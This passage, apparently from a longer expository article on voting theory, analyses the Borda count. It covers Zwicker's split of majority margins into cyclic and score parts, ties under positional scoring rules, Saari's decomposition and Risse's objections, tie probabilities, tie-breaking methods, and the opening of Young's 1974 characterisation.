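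Zwicker traces such a cycle to a cyclic part in every ballot. A voter who ranks A>B>C contributes margins of +1, +1 and −1 around the triangle, which contain a cyclic part of 1/3. The rest of the margins are score differences of 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, which keep one voter's preferences from forming a cycle. The rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B have a cyclic part in one direction, and their reverses have one in the other. The spin is the number of ballots in the first group minus the number in the second, here 15 − 6 = 9. When voters' cyclic parts reinforce each other and their score differences cancel, the result is a majority cycle.

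### Ties and hidden cycles

The split also shows when two alternatives tie. Their Borda totals are equal exactly when the score part of the margin between them is zero, so any margin between them is entirely cyclic. With two ballots A>B>C and one B>C>A, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A are +1, +3 and −1. The cyclic part of each margin is +1, which leaves score parts of 0, +2 and −2. A and B therefore have equal Borda totals, and A's majority over B comes entirely from the cyclic part.

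With four or more alternatives, the cyclic part can combine several loops. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2016) works through an example with 28 voters, who are allowed to rank alternatives as equal.

- 16 voters put a first, b and c together in second place, and d last.
- 8 voters put b first, c second, and a and d together in last place.
- 4 voters put b and c together in first place, d next, and a last.

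On each ballot, an alternative scores the number of alternatives ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The totals are 20 for a, 32 for b, 16 for c and −68 for d. Alternative b has the highest total, but a is the Condorcet winner, with margins of 4 over b, 4 over c and 12 over d.

The score part of a's margin over b is (20 − 32)/4 = −3, and the full margin is 4, so the cyclic part must be +7. Zwicker writes the cyclic part of all the margins as three loops: 7 units from a to b to d and back to a, 4 units from b to c to d and back to b, and 3 units from a to c to d and back to a. In these loops a gains 7 against b and 3 against c and loses 10 against d, so its score doesn't change. The majorities do not form a cycle, since a beats b, b beats c and all three beat d, but a beats b only because of the cyclic part.

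Zwicker suggested in 1991 that the split might help answer Condorcet's complaint that Borda's method can pass over a Condorcet winner. The split identifies where the two methods differ, but it does not show that the Borda count is right to disregard the cyclic part, which comes from real votes. A balanced cycle among three alternatives favours none of them, so voters who produce only such a cycle give no reason to prefer one alternative to another. It doesn't follow that these voters should make no difference when they join others.

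In an example from Goto and Nakada, three of six voters rank A>B>C, two rank B>C>A and one ranks C>A>B. A and B tie at 7 points, C has 4, and A beats B by 4 votes to 2. Twelve more voters then arrive, four with each of the ballots B>A>C, C>B>A and A>C>B. Among these twelve alone, all three alternatives tie. With all eighteen voters, A and B still tie, at 19 points, but B now beats A by 10 votes to 8. A majoritarian will say that the twelve have changed the election. Denying this requires a principle about combining groups of voters. Young's conditions include one, which he used together with this split in his proof.

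### Two sources of a complete tie

In a complete tie all the centred scores are zero, so there are no score differences and the margins are purely cyclic. Conversely, purely cyclic margins add up to zero for every alternative, so all the alternatives tie. Either all the margins are zero, or some majorities exist but each alternative's margins still add up to zero.

With three alternatives, one can tell from the ballots whether a complete tie comes from opposite ballots cancelling or from a majority cycle. Opposite ballots cancel, so only the surplus of each ranking over its reverse matters. Let p be the number of A>B>C ballots minus the number of C>B>A ballots, q the number of B>C>A minus the number of A>C>B, and r the number of C>A>B minus the number of B>A>C. The centred scores are then 2(p − q) for A, 2(q − r) for B and 2(r − p) for C. All three alternatives tie exactly when p, q and r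 are equal, and their common value is also the margin of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. If this value is zero, every ballot can be paired with an opposite one; otherwise, the majorities form a cycle.

In the 21-voter profile, p = 2, q = 7 and r = 0. Each additional ballot changes one of these numbers by one, so making them equal takes at least seven ballots. Five A>C>B ballots lower q to 2, and two C>A>B ballots raise r to 2. All seven new voters rank B last, so B stays at 28 points, while A rises from 16 to 28 and C from 19 to 28. Among the 28 voters, A now beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 15 votes to 13.

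With four or more alternatives, all the margins can be zero even if no ballot is the reverse of another. For example, the ballots A>B>C>D, B>A>D>C, D>C>A>B and C>D>B>A split two to two on every pair, so every alternative has 6 points.

If the margins are purely cyclic and not all zero, there is always a majority cycle, as Zwicker notes in the 2016 paper. Some alternative beats another. The loser's margins sum to zero, so it must beat a third alternative, which must in turn beat another. There are finitely many alternatives, so the chain eventually returns to one it has already passed. With an odd number of voters and strict ballots, no margin can be zero, so every complete tie among three or more alternatives contains a majority cycle.

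A majority cycle does not guarantee a tie, because each alternative's winning and losing margins must also cancel out. Suppose two voters rank A>B>C, two B>C>A and one C>A>B. A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1 and C beats A by 3 to 2. B's larger victory puts it first with 6 points, ahead of A with 5 and C with 4.

On the three ballots constructed earlier for five alternatives, the victories do balance. A beats D and E, B beats A and E, C beats A and B, D beats B and C, and E beats C and D, each time by two votes to one. Every alternative has two wins and two defeats of the same size, so each gets 6 points. They tie only under Borda's equally spaced points. Under plurality, A, C and E would have one vote each, and B and D would have none.

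## When do alternatives tie under other positional scoring rules?

With the ballots E>D>C>B>A, C>B>A>E>D and A>D>B>E>C, all five alternatives tie under Borda's points, but other points can break that complete tie. A and C still tie under any points, because each is ranked first once, third once and last once. They tie even though two of the three voters prefer C to A.

### Counting how often each alternative holds each position

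Suppose a rule gives s1 points for first place, s2 for second and so on down to sm for last. An alternative's total is s1 times its number of first places, plus s2 times its number of second places, and so on. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, defines scoring rules through these counts. Let d1 be the number of x's first places minus the number of y's, d2 the same difference for second places, and so on. Then x and y tie exactly when

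s1 × d1 + s2 × d2 + ... + sm × dm = 0.

Two alternatives x and y tie under every positional scoring rule exactly when they hold each position equally often. If they do, their scores are equal under any such rule. The converse follows from the rules that give 1 point to each of the first k positions and 0 to the rest. A tie under plurality (k = 1) means that x and y have equally many first places. A tie at k = 2 means that they have equally many first and second places combined, and therefore equally many second places. Continuing up to k = m − 1 covers every position, so these m − 1 rules are enough to check whether x and y tie under every rule.

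Ties under fewer rules do not guarantee ties under the others. In *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory*, Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007) prove that several scoring rules can give any combination of results on a single profile, as long as no rule's points are a linear combination of the others' plus a constant. With four alternatives, for example, plurality and Borda can both produce a complete tie on a profile where the points 1, 1, 0, 0 produce any chosen order.

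Some of these ties extend beyond scoring rules. Merlin sets out Young's proof that a method of ranking alternatives must tie x and y when they hold each position equally often, if the method treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike, and respects agreement between groups. Respecting agreement means that if two groups both tie x and y, so does the combined electorate, and if one group puts x ahead while the other puts x ahead or ties them, x comes out ahead overall. The proof builds the profile by adding and subtracting small blocks of ballots, such as the pair A>C>B and B>C>A. Swapping the names A and B leaves this pair unchanged, so the method cannot put either ahead.

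For n voters and m alternatives, a complete tie under every scoring rule requires each alternative to hold each position n/m times, so n must be a multiple of m. Whenever it is, one can construct such a tie by starting with any ranking, repeatedly moving the top alternative to the bottom, and assigning each of the m resulting rankings to n/m voters. For three alternatives, this gives A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, so the majorities can form a cycle even when all the alternatives tie under every scoring rule.

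With three alternatives, a complete tie under every rule requires A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B to be equally common, and likewise their reverses. A is first on the ballots A>B>C and A>C>B, B is second on A>B>C and C>B>A, and C is last on A>B>C and B>A>C. Each of these pairs must make up a third of the ballots, and all three include A>B>C, so the reverses A>C>B, C>B>A and B>A>C must be equally common. The same argument, starting from one of the reverses, shows that A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B must be equally common.

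### At which points do two alternatives tie?

With three alternatives and points 1, t, 0, suppose x has f more first places than y but g fewer second places. Then x leads y by f − gt points, so they tie when f = gt. Unless f and g are both zero, at most one value of t satisfies this. Two alternatives that tie under two different values of t therefore tie under every value.

In the 21-voter profile, A has one more first place than B and 14 fewer second places, so they tie at t = 1/14. Likewise, A and C tie at t = 2/7. B has more first places and more second places than C, so they never tie. The order changes only at these two values of t.

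Daugherty and colleagues use an example with eleven voters in which each pair of alternatives ties at some value of t. Three voters rank A>B>C, two A>C>B, two B>C>A and four C>B>A. The totals are 5 for A, 2 + 7t for B and 4 + 4t for C.

| Value of t | Order |
|---|---|
| below 1/4 | A, C, B |
| 1/4 | A and C tie, then B |
| between 1/4 and 3/7 | C, A, B |
| 3/7 | C, then A and B tie |
| between 3/7 and 2/3 | C, B, A |
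| 2/3 | B and C tie, then A |
| above 2/3 | B, C, A |

Each alternative wins under some rule. One profile of three alternatives can produce at most seven orders, because each of the three pairs can change places only once. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, cites his earlier result that one profile of ten alternatives can produce over 84 million orders, including orders with ties.

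### Opposite ballots

If one voter ranks A>B>C and another C>B>A, every head-to-head contest is a 1–1 tie. Suppose first, second and third place earn 1, t and 0 points. Then A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2t, so all three tie only when t = 1/2, which is the Borda count. B comes last if t is smaller and first if it is larger.

With more alternatives, two opposite ballots together give the alternative ranked kth on one of them the points for kth place plus the points for kth place from the bottom. All the alternatives tie if this sum is the same for every k. In that case, reversing every ballot in a profile also reverses the result, because each alternative's new total is a constant minus its old one.

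With three alternatives, only equally spaced points meet this condition. With four, any points of the form 1, u, 1 − u, 0 meet it. The Borda count has u = 2/3, but the points 2, 1, 1, 0 (u = 1/2) also qualify, as do 6, 5, 1, 0 (u = 5/6), an example from Daugherty and colleagues. According to *How should we score athletes and candidates*, one value can be chosen freely with four or five alternatives, two with six or seven, and so on.

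To separate Borda from these other rules, we need a profile in which every head-to-head contest is tied but the ballots do not form opposite pairs. For example, if four voters cast A>B>C>D, D>C>A>B, D>B>A>C and C>B>A>D, every contest ends 2–2.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Borda | 2, 1, 1, 0 | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
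| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A wins with the points 2, 1, 1, 0, and D wins under plurality. Only Borda's points produce a complete tie here. With the points 1, u, v, 0, the totals are 1 + 3v for A, 3u for B, 1 + u + v for C and 2 for D. These are all equal only if v = 1/3 and u = 2/3, which gives Borda's points divided by 3.

A similar argument works for any number of alternatives. Suppose one voter ranks x immediately above y, and another ranks y immediately above x elsewhere on the ballot. If both voters swap the two, every majority margin stays the same. But x's points lead over y falls by twice the gap between their positions on the first ballot and rises by twice the gap on the second. The lead is sure to stay the same only if the gaps between adjacent positions are all equal. Daugherty and colleagues prove by algebra that the totals can be computed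 from the head-to-head votes only under Borda's points, the same points in reverse, or rules that give every position the same points.

Under other scoring rules, the head-to-head results may not restrict the outcome at all. Saari shows that for three alternatives and any t other than 1/2, every ordering of the totals can occur with every combination of pairwise winners. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) restates this contrast with the Borda count for positional rules in general.

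One can also single out Borda without mentioning head-to-head contests. *How should we score athletes and candidates* combines the reversal condition with the condition that removing an alternative every voter ranks last must not change the order of the others. If everyone ranks D last, the points 2, 1, 1, 0 leave 2, 1, 1 for the other three, which is equivalent to plurality. These gaps are unequal, but reversal requires equal gaps with three alternatives. So with four alternatives the first two gaps must be equal, and reversal makes the last gap equal to the first.

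### What makes the rules disagree?

Saari explains the disagreements among scoring rules for three alternatives with a simple identity. The points 1, t, 0 are half of 2, 1, 0 plus t − 1/2 for second place. An alternative's total is therefore

half its Borda total + (t − 1/2) × its number of second places.

Two alternatives that tie under Borda tie under every other rule only if they also have equally many second places.

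In one of Saari's examples, five voters rank A>C>B, five B>C>A, three A>B>C and three C>B>A. Each ballot is matched by its reverse, so every pairwise contest is tied and each alternative has 16 Borda points. But A has no second places, B has 6 and C has 10. Plurality gives A 8 points, B 5 and C 3, while the veto rule gives them 8, 11 and 13 respectively. If all sixteen voters reverse their ballots, the profile stays the same, so plurality still elects A.

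Saari then splits every profile of three alternatives into four parts. Some parts involve removing ballots, so they are best read as changes to an existing profile. The table shows the Basic and Reversal parts for A; B and C have their own versions.

| Part | Change to the ballots | Effect on totals under 1, t, 0 | Effect head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Add one of each of the six rankings | All gain equally | None |
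| Basic | Add one of each ranking with A first, remove one of each with A last | A gains 3 points on each rival | A gains on both rivals |
| Condorcet | Add A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, remove their reverses | None | A gains on B, B on C and C on A |
| Reversal | Add one of each ranking with A first or last, remove two of each with A second | A gains 3(1 − 2t) points on each rival | None |

The Basic part gives the same order under all scoring rules and in the head-to-head contests. The Reversal part causes every disagreement among scoring rules, and its effect vanishes only at t = 1/2. The Condorcet part produces the cyclic component of the majority margins and causes every disagreement between Borda and the head-to-head results. When another scoring rule disagrees with the majorities, the cause may be the Reversal part, the Condorcet part or both.

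Another of Saari's profiles combines the two effects. Of 114 voters, 33 rank A>B>C, 25 B>A>C, 25 C>A>B, 17 C>B>A and 14 B>C>A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by 58 votes to 56. B wins the Borda count with 128 points to A's 116 and C's 98. C wins under plurality with 42 first places, against 39 for B and 33 for A. A and B have 50 second places each, so B stays 6 points ahead of A for every t, and therefore no scoring rule elects the Condorcet winner. C has only 14 second places, so it ties with B at t = 1/12 and falls behind B for larger t.

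Saari concludes that the Basic part should decide the election. The Borda count is the only scoring rule whose result always matches that of the Basic part, since neither the Reversal part nor the Condorcet part affects the order of the Borda totals. He extends the theory to any number of alternatives in *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (2000).

His conclusion assumes that opposite ballots should cancel and that a balanced cycle such as A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B should count as a tie. On the first premise, Saari challenges anyone who prefers another scoring rule to say whether A>B>C and C>B>A together should count for B or against it, and by how much. The philosopher Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, accepts the first premise but mentions a possible answer. One voter ranks C last and the other ranks A last, but neither ranks B last, which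 might count for B and so favour a t above 1/2. Someone who wants the winner to be many voters' first choice could argue for a t below 1/2. Both answers are coherent, but they depend on giving special value to first or last places, and not only on how many voters prefer one alternative to another.

### Is a balanced cycle really a tie?

All scoring rules tie the alternatives in a balanced cycle, so Saari's second premise doesn't help to choose among those rules. It matters when we compare the Borda count with methods based on majorities.

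In Condorcet's own example, B wins the Borda count although A is the Condorcet winner. Of the 81 voters, 30 rank A>B>C, 1 A>C>B, 10 C>A>B, 1 C>B>A, 10 B>C>A and 29 B>A>C. We can remove ten sets of A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, and one set of the three reverse rankings, because each set gives all three candidates equal Borda points. This leaves 20 ballots A>B>C and 28 ballots B>A>C, so B now beats A by 28 to 20. Saari therefore takes the example as evidence against Condorcet's method, not against Borda's.

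Risse objects that removing a balanced cycle is not neutral between opposing views about a pair. The rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B together contain two votes for A over B and one for B over A. In Condorcet's example, 21 of the 33 voters removed prefer A to B and 12 prefer B to A, and removing them turns A's narrow majority over B into a defeat.

Saari accepts the premise because each alternative stands once in each position, so none has an advantage. Risse replies that this concerns fairness to candidates and does not establish that the voters can be removed without changing what the electorate wants. He also gives a profile in which the two ideas of balance agree. Its four ballots are A>B>C>D, B>A>D>C and the reverse of each. Each alternative stands once in each position and every pairwise contest is tied, so a majoritarian can accept the profile's removal.

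Saari also argues that pairwise voting loses the information that voters have consistent rankings. The three ballots of a balanced cycle give the same head-to-head votes as two voters who each prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and one with the opposite preferences. A cycle would be the natural result for those voters. The same pairwise preferences can be divided among three voters in five ways, four of which include at least one voter with cyclic preferences. Saari concludes that majority voting produces a cycle because it treats the rational voters like these irrational ones.

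Risse answers that the Borda count requires every voter to submit a ranking, so a majoritarian may assume rankings too, which excludes the irrational voters. Saari's argument also proves less than he wants because one can compute Borda totals from the head-to-head votes alone. The totals would be the same for the irrational voters as for the rational ones, so the Borda count does not use the lost information either.

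Risse's own majoritarian method chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, counted over all voters and pairs. In Condorcet's example, A>B>C agrees with 41 + 60 + 69 = 170 of them and B>A>C with 169, so A comes first. Removing two opposite ballots, or any group of voters who are evenly split on every pair, does not change the result, but removing a balanced cycle can. Risse argues that whether to remove one depends on the purpose of the vote. A balanced cycle adds nothing to a measure of how high each alternative stands in the voters' rankings, but its votes count if the purpose is to find the ranking with the most support in pairwise comparisons.

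## How likely are ties, and how can they be broken?

Three voters whose rankings form a balanced cycle have three Borda winners, though they may need a single one. How often ties occur depends on how people vote. Theorists usually start from the impartial culture model, in which each voter independently picks one of the m! possible rankings at random, all equally likely. The model does not describe real voters, because they share interests and information, but it is a benchmark that favours no alternative and keeps the mathematics manageable.

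### A walk on a triangular grid

With three alternatives and the points 1, 0 and −1, the ballot A>B>C adds (1, 0, −1) to the totals of A, B and C. Each of the other five rankings adds the same numbers in another order. The totals always sum to zero, so one can plot them as a position in a plane. Each ballot moves that position by a step of the same length in one of six directions, spaced 60 degrees apart, and the positions that ballots can reach form a triangular grid.

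Each ballot counted is one step of a random walk on this grid, and all three alternatives tie exactly when the walk ends where it began. For example, two opposite ballots are a step out and a step back, and a balanced cycle is a walk around a triangle.

*Number of n-step closed paths on hexagonal lattice*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists numbers that also count the routes from (0, 0, 0) to (n, n, n) in which each step adds the Borda points 2, 1 and 0 in any order.

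| Voters | Profiles with a complete tie | All profiles | Probability | √3/(2πn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 12 | 216 | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 90 | 1,296 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 360 | 7,776 | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1,588,356 | 60,466,176 | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The first four counts are easy to check, because a complete tie among three alternatives always consists of opposite pairs, balanced cycles or both.

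- With two voters, the second ballot must reverse the first, which gives 6 profiles.
- With three, the ballots must form one of the two balanced cycles, each of which the voters can cast in 6 orders, so there are 12 profiles.
- With four, there are two opposite pairs. If the pairs are the same, there are 3 choices and 6 orders. If they differ, there are 3 choices and 24 orders. That makes 18 + 72 = 90.
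- With five, there is a cycle and an opposite pair, which allows 2 × 3 choices. One ranking occurs twice, so each choice has 5!/2 = 60 orders, and the total is 360.

The approximation in the last column comes from the normal distribution. A's points from one random ballot have mean 0 and variance 2/3, and their covariance with B's points is −1/3. For large n, the totals of A and B are therefore roughly normal, with a density at (0, 0) of

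1/(2πn√((2/3)² − (1/3)²)) = √3/(2πn), or about 0.28/n.

The two totals can be any pair of whole numbers, so this density is also approximately the probability that both are zero, in which case C's total is zero too. For 21 voters the formula gives 1.31 per cent, and the exact figure is 1.28 per cent.

Marchant (2001), in *The probability of ties with scoring methods*, connected ties to random walks for scoring methods in general. He concluded that a tie among all candidates is very unlikely and becomes less likely with more voters or more candidates. In the table, however, a tie is more likely with four voters than with three. Marchant's *Cooperative phenomena in crystals and the probability of tied Borda count elections* (2002) applied a formula for closed walks on the triangular grid to Borda elections. The physicist Cyril Domb had published the formula in 1960 in a study of crystals, but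 a factor l! had apparently become a 1 in typesetting, and Marchant corrected it.

In slides for a student conference, Adam Margulies calls a complete tie "elementary" if it contains no smaller complete tie. R. Dai had proved that only five exist for three alternatives: the three opposite pairs and the two balanced cycles. Elementary ties are much harder to count for four alternatives. A computer search found 8,320 with up to ten voters, and the search was unfinished.

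These probabilities depend heavily on the model. Under another benchmark, impartial anonymous culture, every possible tally of how many voters cast each ranking is equally likely. With 21 voters and three alternatives, 188 of the 65,780 tallies give a complete tie, or 0.29 per cent, which is less than a quarter of the figure under impartial culture. Impartial culture tends to produce similar numbers of all six rankings, which keeps the totals close together, whereas under impartial anonymous culture a tally of 21 identical ballots is as likely as any other.

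### Ties between two alternatives

A tie between two alternatives is much more common than a complete tie. Consider x and y, with one other alternative z. On a random ballot, x gains 2 points on y with probability 1/6 (x>z>y) and 1 point with probability 1/3 (x>y>z or z>x>y). It loses the same amounts with the same probabilities. The mean is zero and the variance is

2 × (1/6 × 4 + 1/3 × 1) = 2.

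After n ballots the variance of x's lead is 2n, so by the normal approximation the lead is zero with probability 1/√(2π × 2n), or about 0.28/√n. This is 2.8 per cent with 100 voters and 0.28 per cent with 10,000.

Only some of these ties affect who wins. Reversing all the ballots turns a tie for first place into a tie for last, so apart from complete ties the two are equally likely. Each of the three pairs therefore ties for first place with probability of about 0.14/√n, and the chance of any tie for first is about 0.42/√n. With 21 voters, that chance is about 8.5 per cent after allowing for complete ties, so a small committee that uses the Borda count should expect to need a tie-break eventually.

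The Borda count produces fewer ties than plurality because its totals spread out more. Under plurality with three alternatives, one alternative's lead over another changes by at most one vote per ballot. The variance per ballot is only 2/3, so two given alternatives tie with probability of about 0.49/√n, where n is the number of ballots. Under Borda with m alternatives, the variance per ballot is m(m + 1)/6. For ten alternatives, this lowers the probability for a given pair to about 0.09/√n. In simulations in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) where all rankings were equally likely, building a collective ranking from Borda totals ran into ties in 0.2 rounds on average, compared with about 2 for methods based on plurality.

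### Beyond impartial culture

Marchant's results covered ties among all alternatives for certain scoring methods, including Borda but not plurality. He left open how likely ties are under other rules and among only some of the alternatives. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, answered this for many rules and a much wider range of assumptions about voters.

In Xia's model, an adversary picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a fixed set of distributions, trying to make a tie as likely as possible. The distributions may differ between voters, but each must give every ranking at least some minimum positive probability. The voters then draw their ballots independently. Impartial culture is the special case in which the set contains only the uniform distribution.

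Xia proved that, for a fixed number of alternatives and any scoring rule with whole-number points, the probability that exactly k alternatives tie for first place behaves in one of three ways.

- It is zero if no profile with n voters produces such a tie.
- It shrinks exponentially as n grows if no mixture of the available distributions makes at least k alternatives tie for first on average.
- Otherwise it shrinks in proportion to 1/n^((k−1)/2).

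The exponent in the third case depends on how many equations a tie must satisfy. A tie among k alternatives requires k − 1 independent equalities, each of which reduces the probability by a factor of about √n. The probability of a two-way tie therefore falls like 1/√n and that of a three-way tie like 1/n, as in the calculations above. This requires the points to be whole numbers, or fractions, which can be scaled up to whole numbers. If second place is worth an irrational t, two of three alternatives tie only if they have equally many first places and equally many second places. Because this requires two equalities, even a two-way tie has a probability of order 1/n.

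The second case is normal when voters lean towards one alternative. Suppose that each of 10,000 voters picks x>z>y with probability 0.1 and otherwise picks a ranking at random. On average, x gains 0.2 points on y per ballot. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the probability that x fails to finish ahead of y is below e^(−50), which is less than one in 10^21. Under impartial culture, x and y would tie in about one election in 350. Whether a large electorate runs a real risk of a tie therefore depends on how evenly its opinions are balanced, and impartial culture assumes that they are perfectly balanced.

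In *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022), Xia extended the analysis to near-ties. The results cover Borda and many other rules, under a large class of models that includes impartial culture. In these cases, the chance that B out of n voters could change the winner by voting differently is of order B/√n until B reaches about √n, after which it no longer shrinks as the electorate grows. Among 10,000 voters, groups of around a hundred could often change the winner if opinion were perfectly balanced.

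Xia also counted ties in 307 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The Borda count produced a tie for first place in 1.6 per cent of them, plurality in 4.6 per cent, and instant runoff in 7.5 per cent. The veto rule produced one in 31.3 per cent, mostly where there were more alternatives than voters, because two or more alternatives that no voter ranks last tie for first under that rule. The Borda figure represents only about five sets, and not all the data come from actual elections, so the order of the rules is more informative than the percentages.

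Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head wins, tied in 2.6 per cent of the PrefLib profiles. Under impartial culture, though, the probability of a tie usually does not approach zero as the electorate grows, because an alternative's number of wins can take only a few values however many people vote. One way to break these ties is to choose the tied alternative with the highest Borda score. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) discusses this combination and notes that equal Borda sums are extraordinarily rare in large political elections.

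### Why no rule can always choose one winner fairly

No tie-breaking rule can always choose a single winner from the ballots alone while treating all voters and all alternatives alike. If three voters cast the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Treating voters alike then requires the winner to stay the same, but treating alternatives alike requires it to change.

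Suppose such a rule elects A. If the rule treats alternatives alike (neutrality), B must win after the renaming. If it treats voters alike (anonymity), A must still win. Both cannot win, because the rule names a single winner. The same contradiction arises if the rule elects B or C, since the renaming moves all three alternatives.

*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives an even shorter version with two voters who cast A>B and B>A. It also cites Hervé Moulin's exact condition. The impossibility holds when m is a sum of divisors of n, each greater than 1, and otherwise some rule meets all the requirements. For three alternatives, it therefore holds only when n is a multiple of three.

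Even when Moulin's condition holds, an even-handed rule may have to elect a bad alternative. Suppose two voters cast A>B>C and B>A>C. Swapping the names A and B leaves the same two ballots, so an even-handed rule can elect neither A nor B and must choose C, which both voters rank last. A tie-break for the Borda count has to choose A or B, so it must treat either the voters or the alternatives unequally.

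With three alternatives, Borda ties can always be broken without favouring any voter or alternative only if the number of voters, n, is divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Renaming the alternatives changes every strict ranking, so a renaming that leaves the collection of ballots as a whole unchanged must swap the ballots in pairs or rotate them in threes. This is impossible with, for example, five or seven voters. One can then pick any tied alternative as the winner in one profile and apply each renaming to both the profile and its winner without contradiction.

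### Six ways of dealing with a tie

The usual tie-breaking methods can disagree. Suppose two of seven voters rank the candidates A>B>C, two rank them B>A>C, two rank them C>B>A and one ranks them A>C>B. A and B tie with 8 points each, and C has 5.

| Method | Winner here | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | A | Equal treatment of alternatives |
| Casting vote of a chair who voted B>A>C | B | Equal treatment of voters |
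| Lot | A or B, with equal chances | A result that depends only on the ballots |
| Head-to-head result | B, by 4 votes to 3 | A single winner in every case |
| Number of first places | A, by 3 to 2 | A single winner in every case |
| No tie-break | A and B | A single winner |

A fixed order of the alternatives always produces a winner and leaves nothing to dispute when a tie occurs, but it permanently favours some alternatives. An order based on seniority or incumbency does the same, even if people find it easier to justify. A casting vote instead favours one voter, the chair. If the chair has already voted, that ballot counts twice, and if the chair votes only in a tie, the other voters have no equivalent right. Either way, exchanging two voters' ballots can change the winner.

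A fair lot gives the tied alternatives equal chances and ignores who cast which ballot, so it treats everyone alike before the draw. The proof above does not apply to it because a lot can produce different winners from the same ballots. One can also draw a voter at random and follow her ballot. In the example, this gives B a chance of 4/7, since four of the seven voters prefer B to A. Whichever lot is used, the rules should cover ties of any size. Xia points out that Alabama's 2019 election code requires the sheriff to draw lots when the top two candidates for a county office tie, but does not provide for a tie among three or more.

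The head-to-head result and the number of first places depend only on the ballots and treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike, so by the proof they must sometimes fail to produce a winner. Both fail on the three-ballot cycle. With an odd number of voters, the head-to-head result always settles a tie between two alternatives. It can never settle a complete tie, because an alternative that beat all the others would have an above-average Borda total. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses the points only if there isn't, would also choose B from the seven ballots, since B also beats C by 4 to 3.

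Breaking ties by counting first places favours divisive alternatives. With three alternatives, if x has f more first places than a rival with the same Borda total, it must have 2f fewer second places and therefore f more last places. In the example, A has three first places and two last places, while B has two first places and one last place. A tie-break that chose the alternative with the fewest last places would be just as even-handed and would elect B. Someone who chose the Borda count because it gives equal weight to each step on the ballot has no obvious reason to prefer either tie-break.

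Xia proposes tie-breaks that favour no voter and no alternative's name wherever this is possible, and proves that such a tie-break always exists. For example, all three alternatives tie on the two ballots A>B>C and C>B>A. Swapping A and C gives the same pair of ballots, so only B can win without favouring a voter or a name. Breaking the tie by counting first places would eliminate B and leave A and C tied.

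*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a simpler method of this kind. Among the rankings whose number of ballots no other ranking shares, Xia takes the one with the most ballots and elects the tied alternative it places highest. The method can fail only if every ranking has the same number of ballots as some other ranking. For common rules and under natural assumptions, breaking ties by a fixed order or a fixed voter's ranking violates equal treatment with a probability of order 1/√n in the worst case, where n is the number of voters. With three alternatives, Xia's method reduces this to order 1/n^(3/2), so a hundred times as many voters make a violation about a thousand times rarer, rather than ten. But its choice can be hard to defend to the losing side. In the seven-voter example, the deciding ranking is A>C>B, which only one voter cast, because three other rankings have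 two ballots each and the remaining two have none.

Leaving a tie unbroken treats everyone alike, and it suits a shortlist or a prize that the winners can share. For an office with one holder, it only postpones the decision. When Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied in the electoral college in the 1800 United States presidential election, the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. Theorists such as Young keep all the tied winners so that no property of the rule depends on an arbitrary tie-break.

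## What did Young prove in 1974?

Young (1974), in *An axiomatization of Borda's rule*, proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all of a list of conditions. Theorists call a result of this kind a characterisation. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies a few reasonable-looking conditions on how to turn voters' rankings into a collective one. In a remark that Merlin quotes, Young wrote that such results leave open "the problem of defining what can be done", and his 1974 paper solved part of that problem.

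### Electorates of any size

Young fixes a finite set of alternatives and assumes an unlimited supply of potential voters. Any finite group of these voters may hold an election in which each member strictly ranks the alternatives. The group's rankings form a profile P, and a rule f assigns every such profile a non-empty set of winners, f(P).

Arrow kept the list of voters fixed, but Young let it vary because one of his conditions compares the results in two separate groups with the result when they vote together. If P and Q are the profiles of two groups with no member in common, P + Q is the profile of the combined group.

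### The four conditions

Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives on the ballots renames the winners in the same way. For any renaming σ, f(σ(P)) = σ(f(P)). Suppose two voters rank A>B>C and one ranks B>C>A, so that A and B tie for first place under Borda with 4 points each. If B and C exchange names, the ballots become two A>C>B and one C>B>A, and the winners must be A and C. The Borda count satisfies neutrality because an alternative's points depend only on its positions on the ballots.

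Consistency applies when two groups have at least one winner in common. Those common winners, and no others, must win when the groups vote together:

if f(P) ∩ f(Q) is not empty, then f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q).

The three voters above elect A and B. Suppose a fourth voter joins them, who ranks A>C>B and would elect A if voting alone. Consistency then requires A to be the only winner, so the fourth voter breaks the tie. The Borda totals of the four voters are 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C.

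Borda satisfies consistency because an alternative's overall total is the sum of its totals in the two groups. An alternative with the highest total in both groups therefore has the highest overall total. Any alternative that loses in at least one group has a lower total there than the common winner and no higher a total in the other group, so its overall total is lower.

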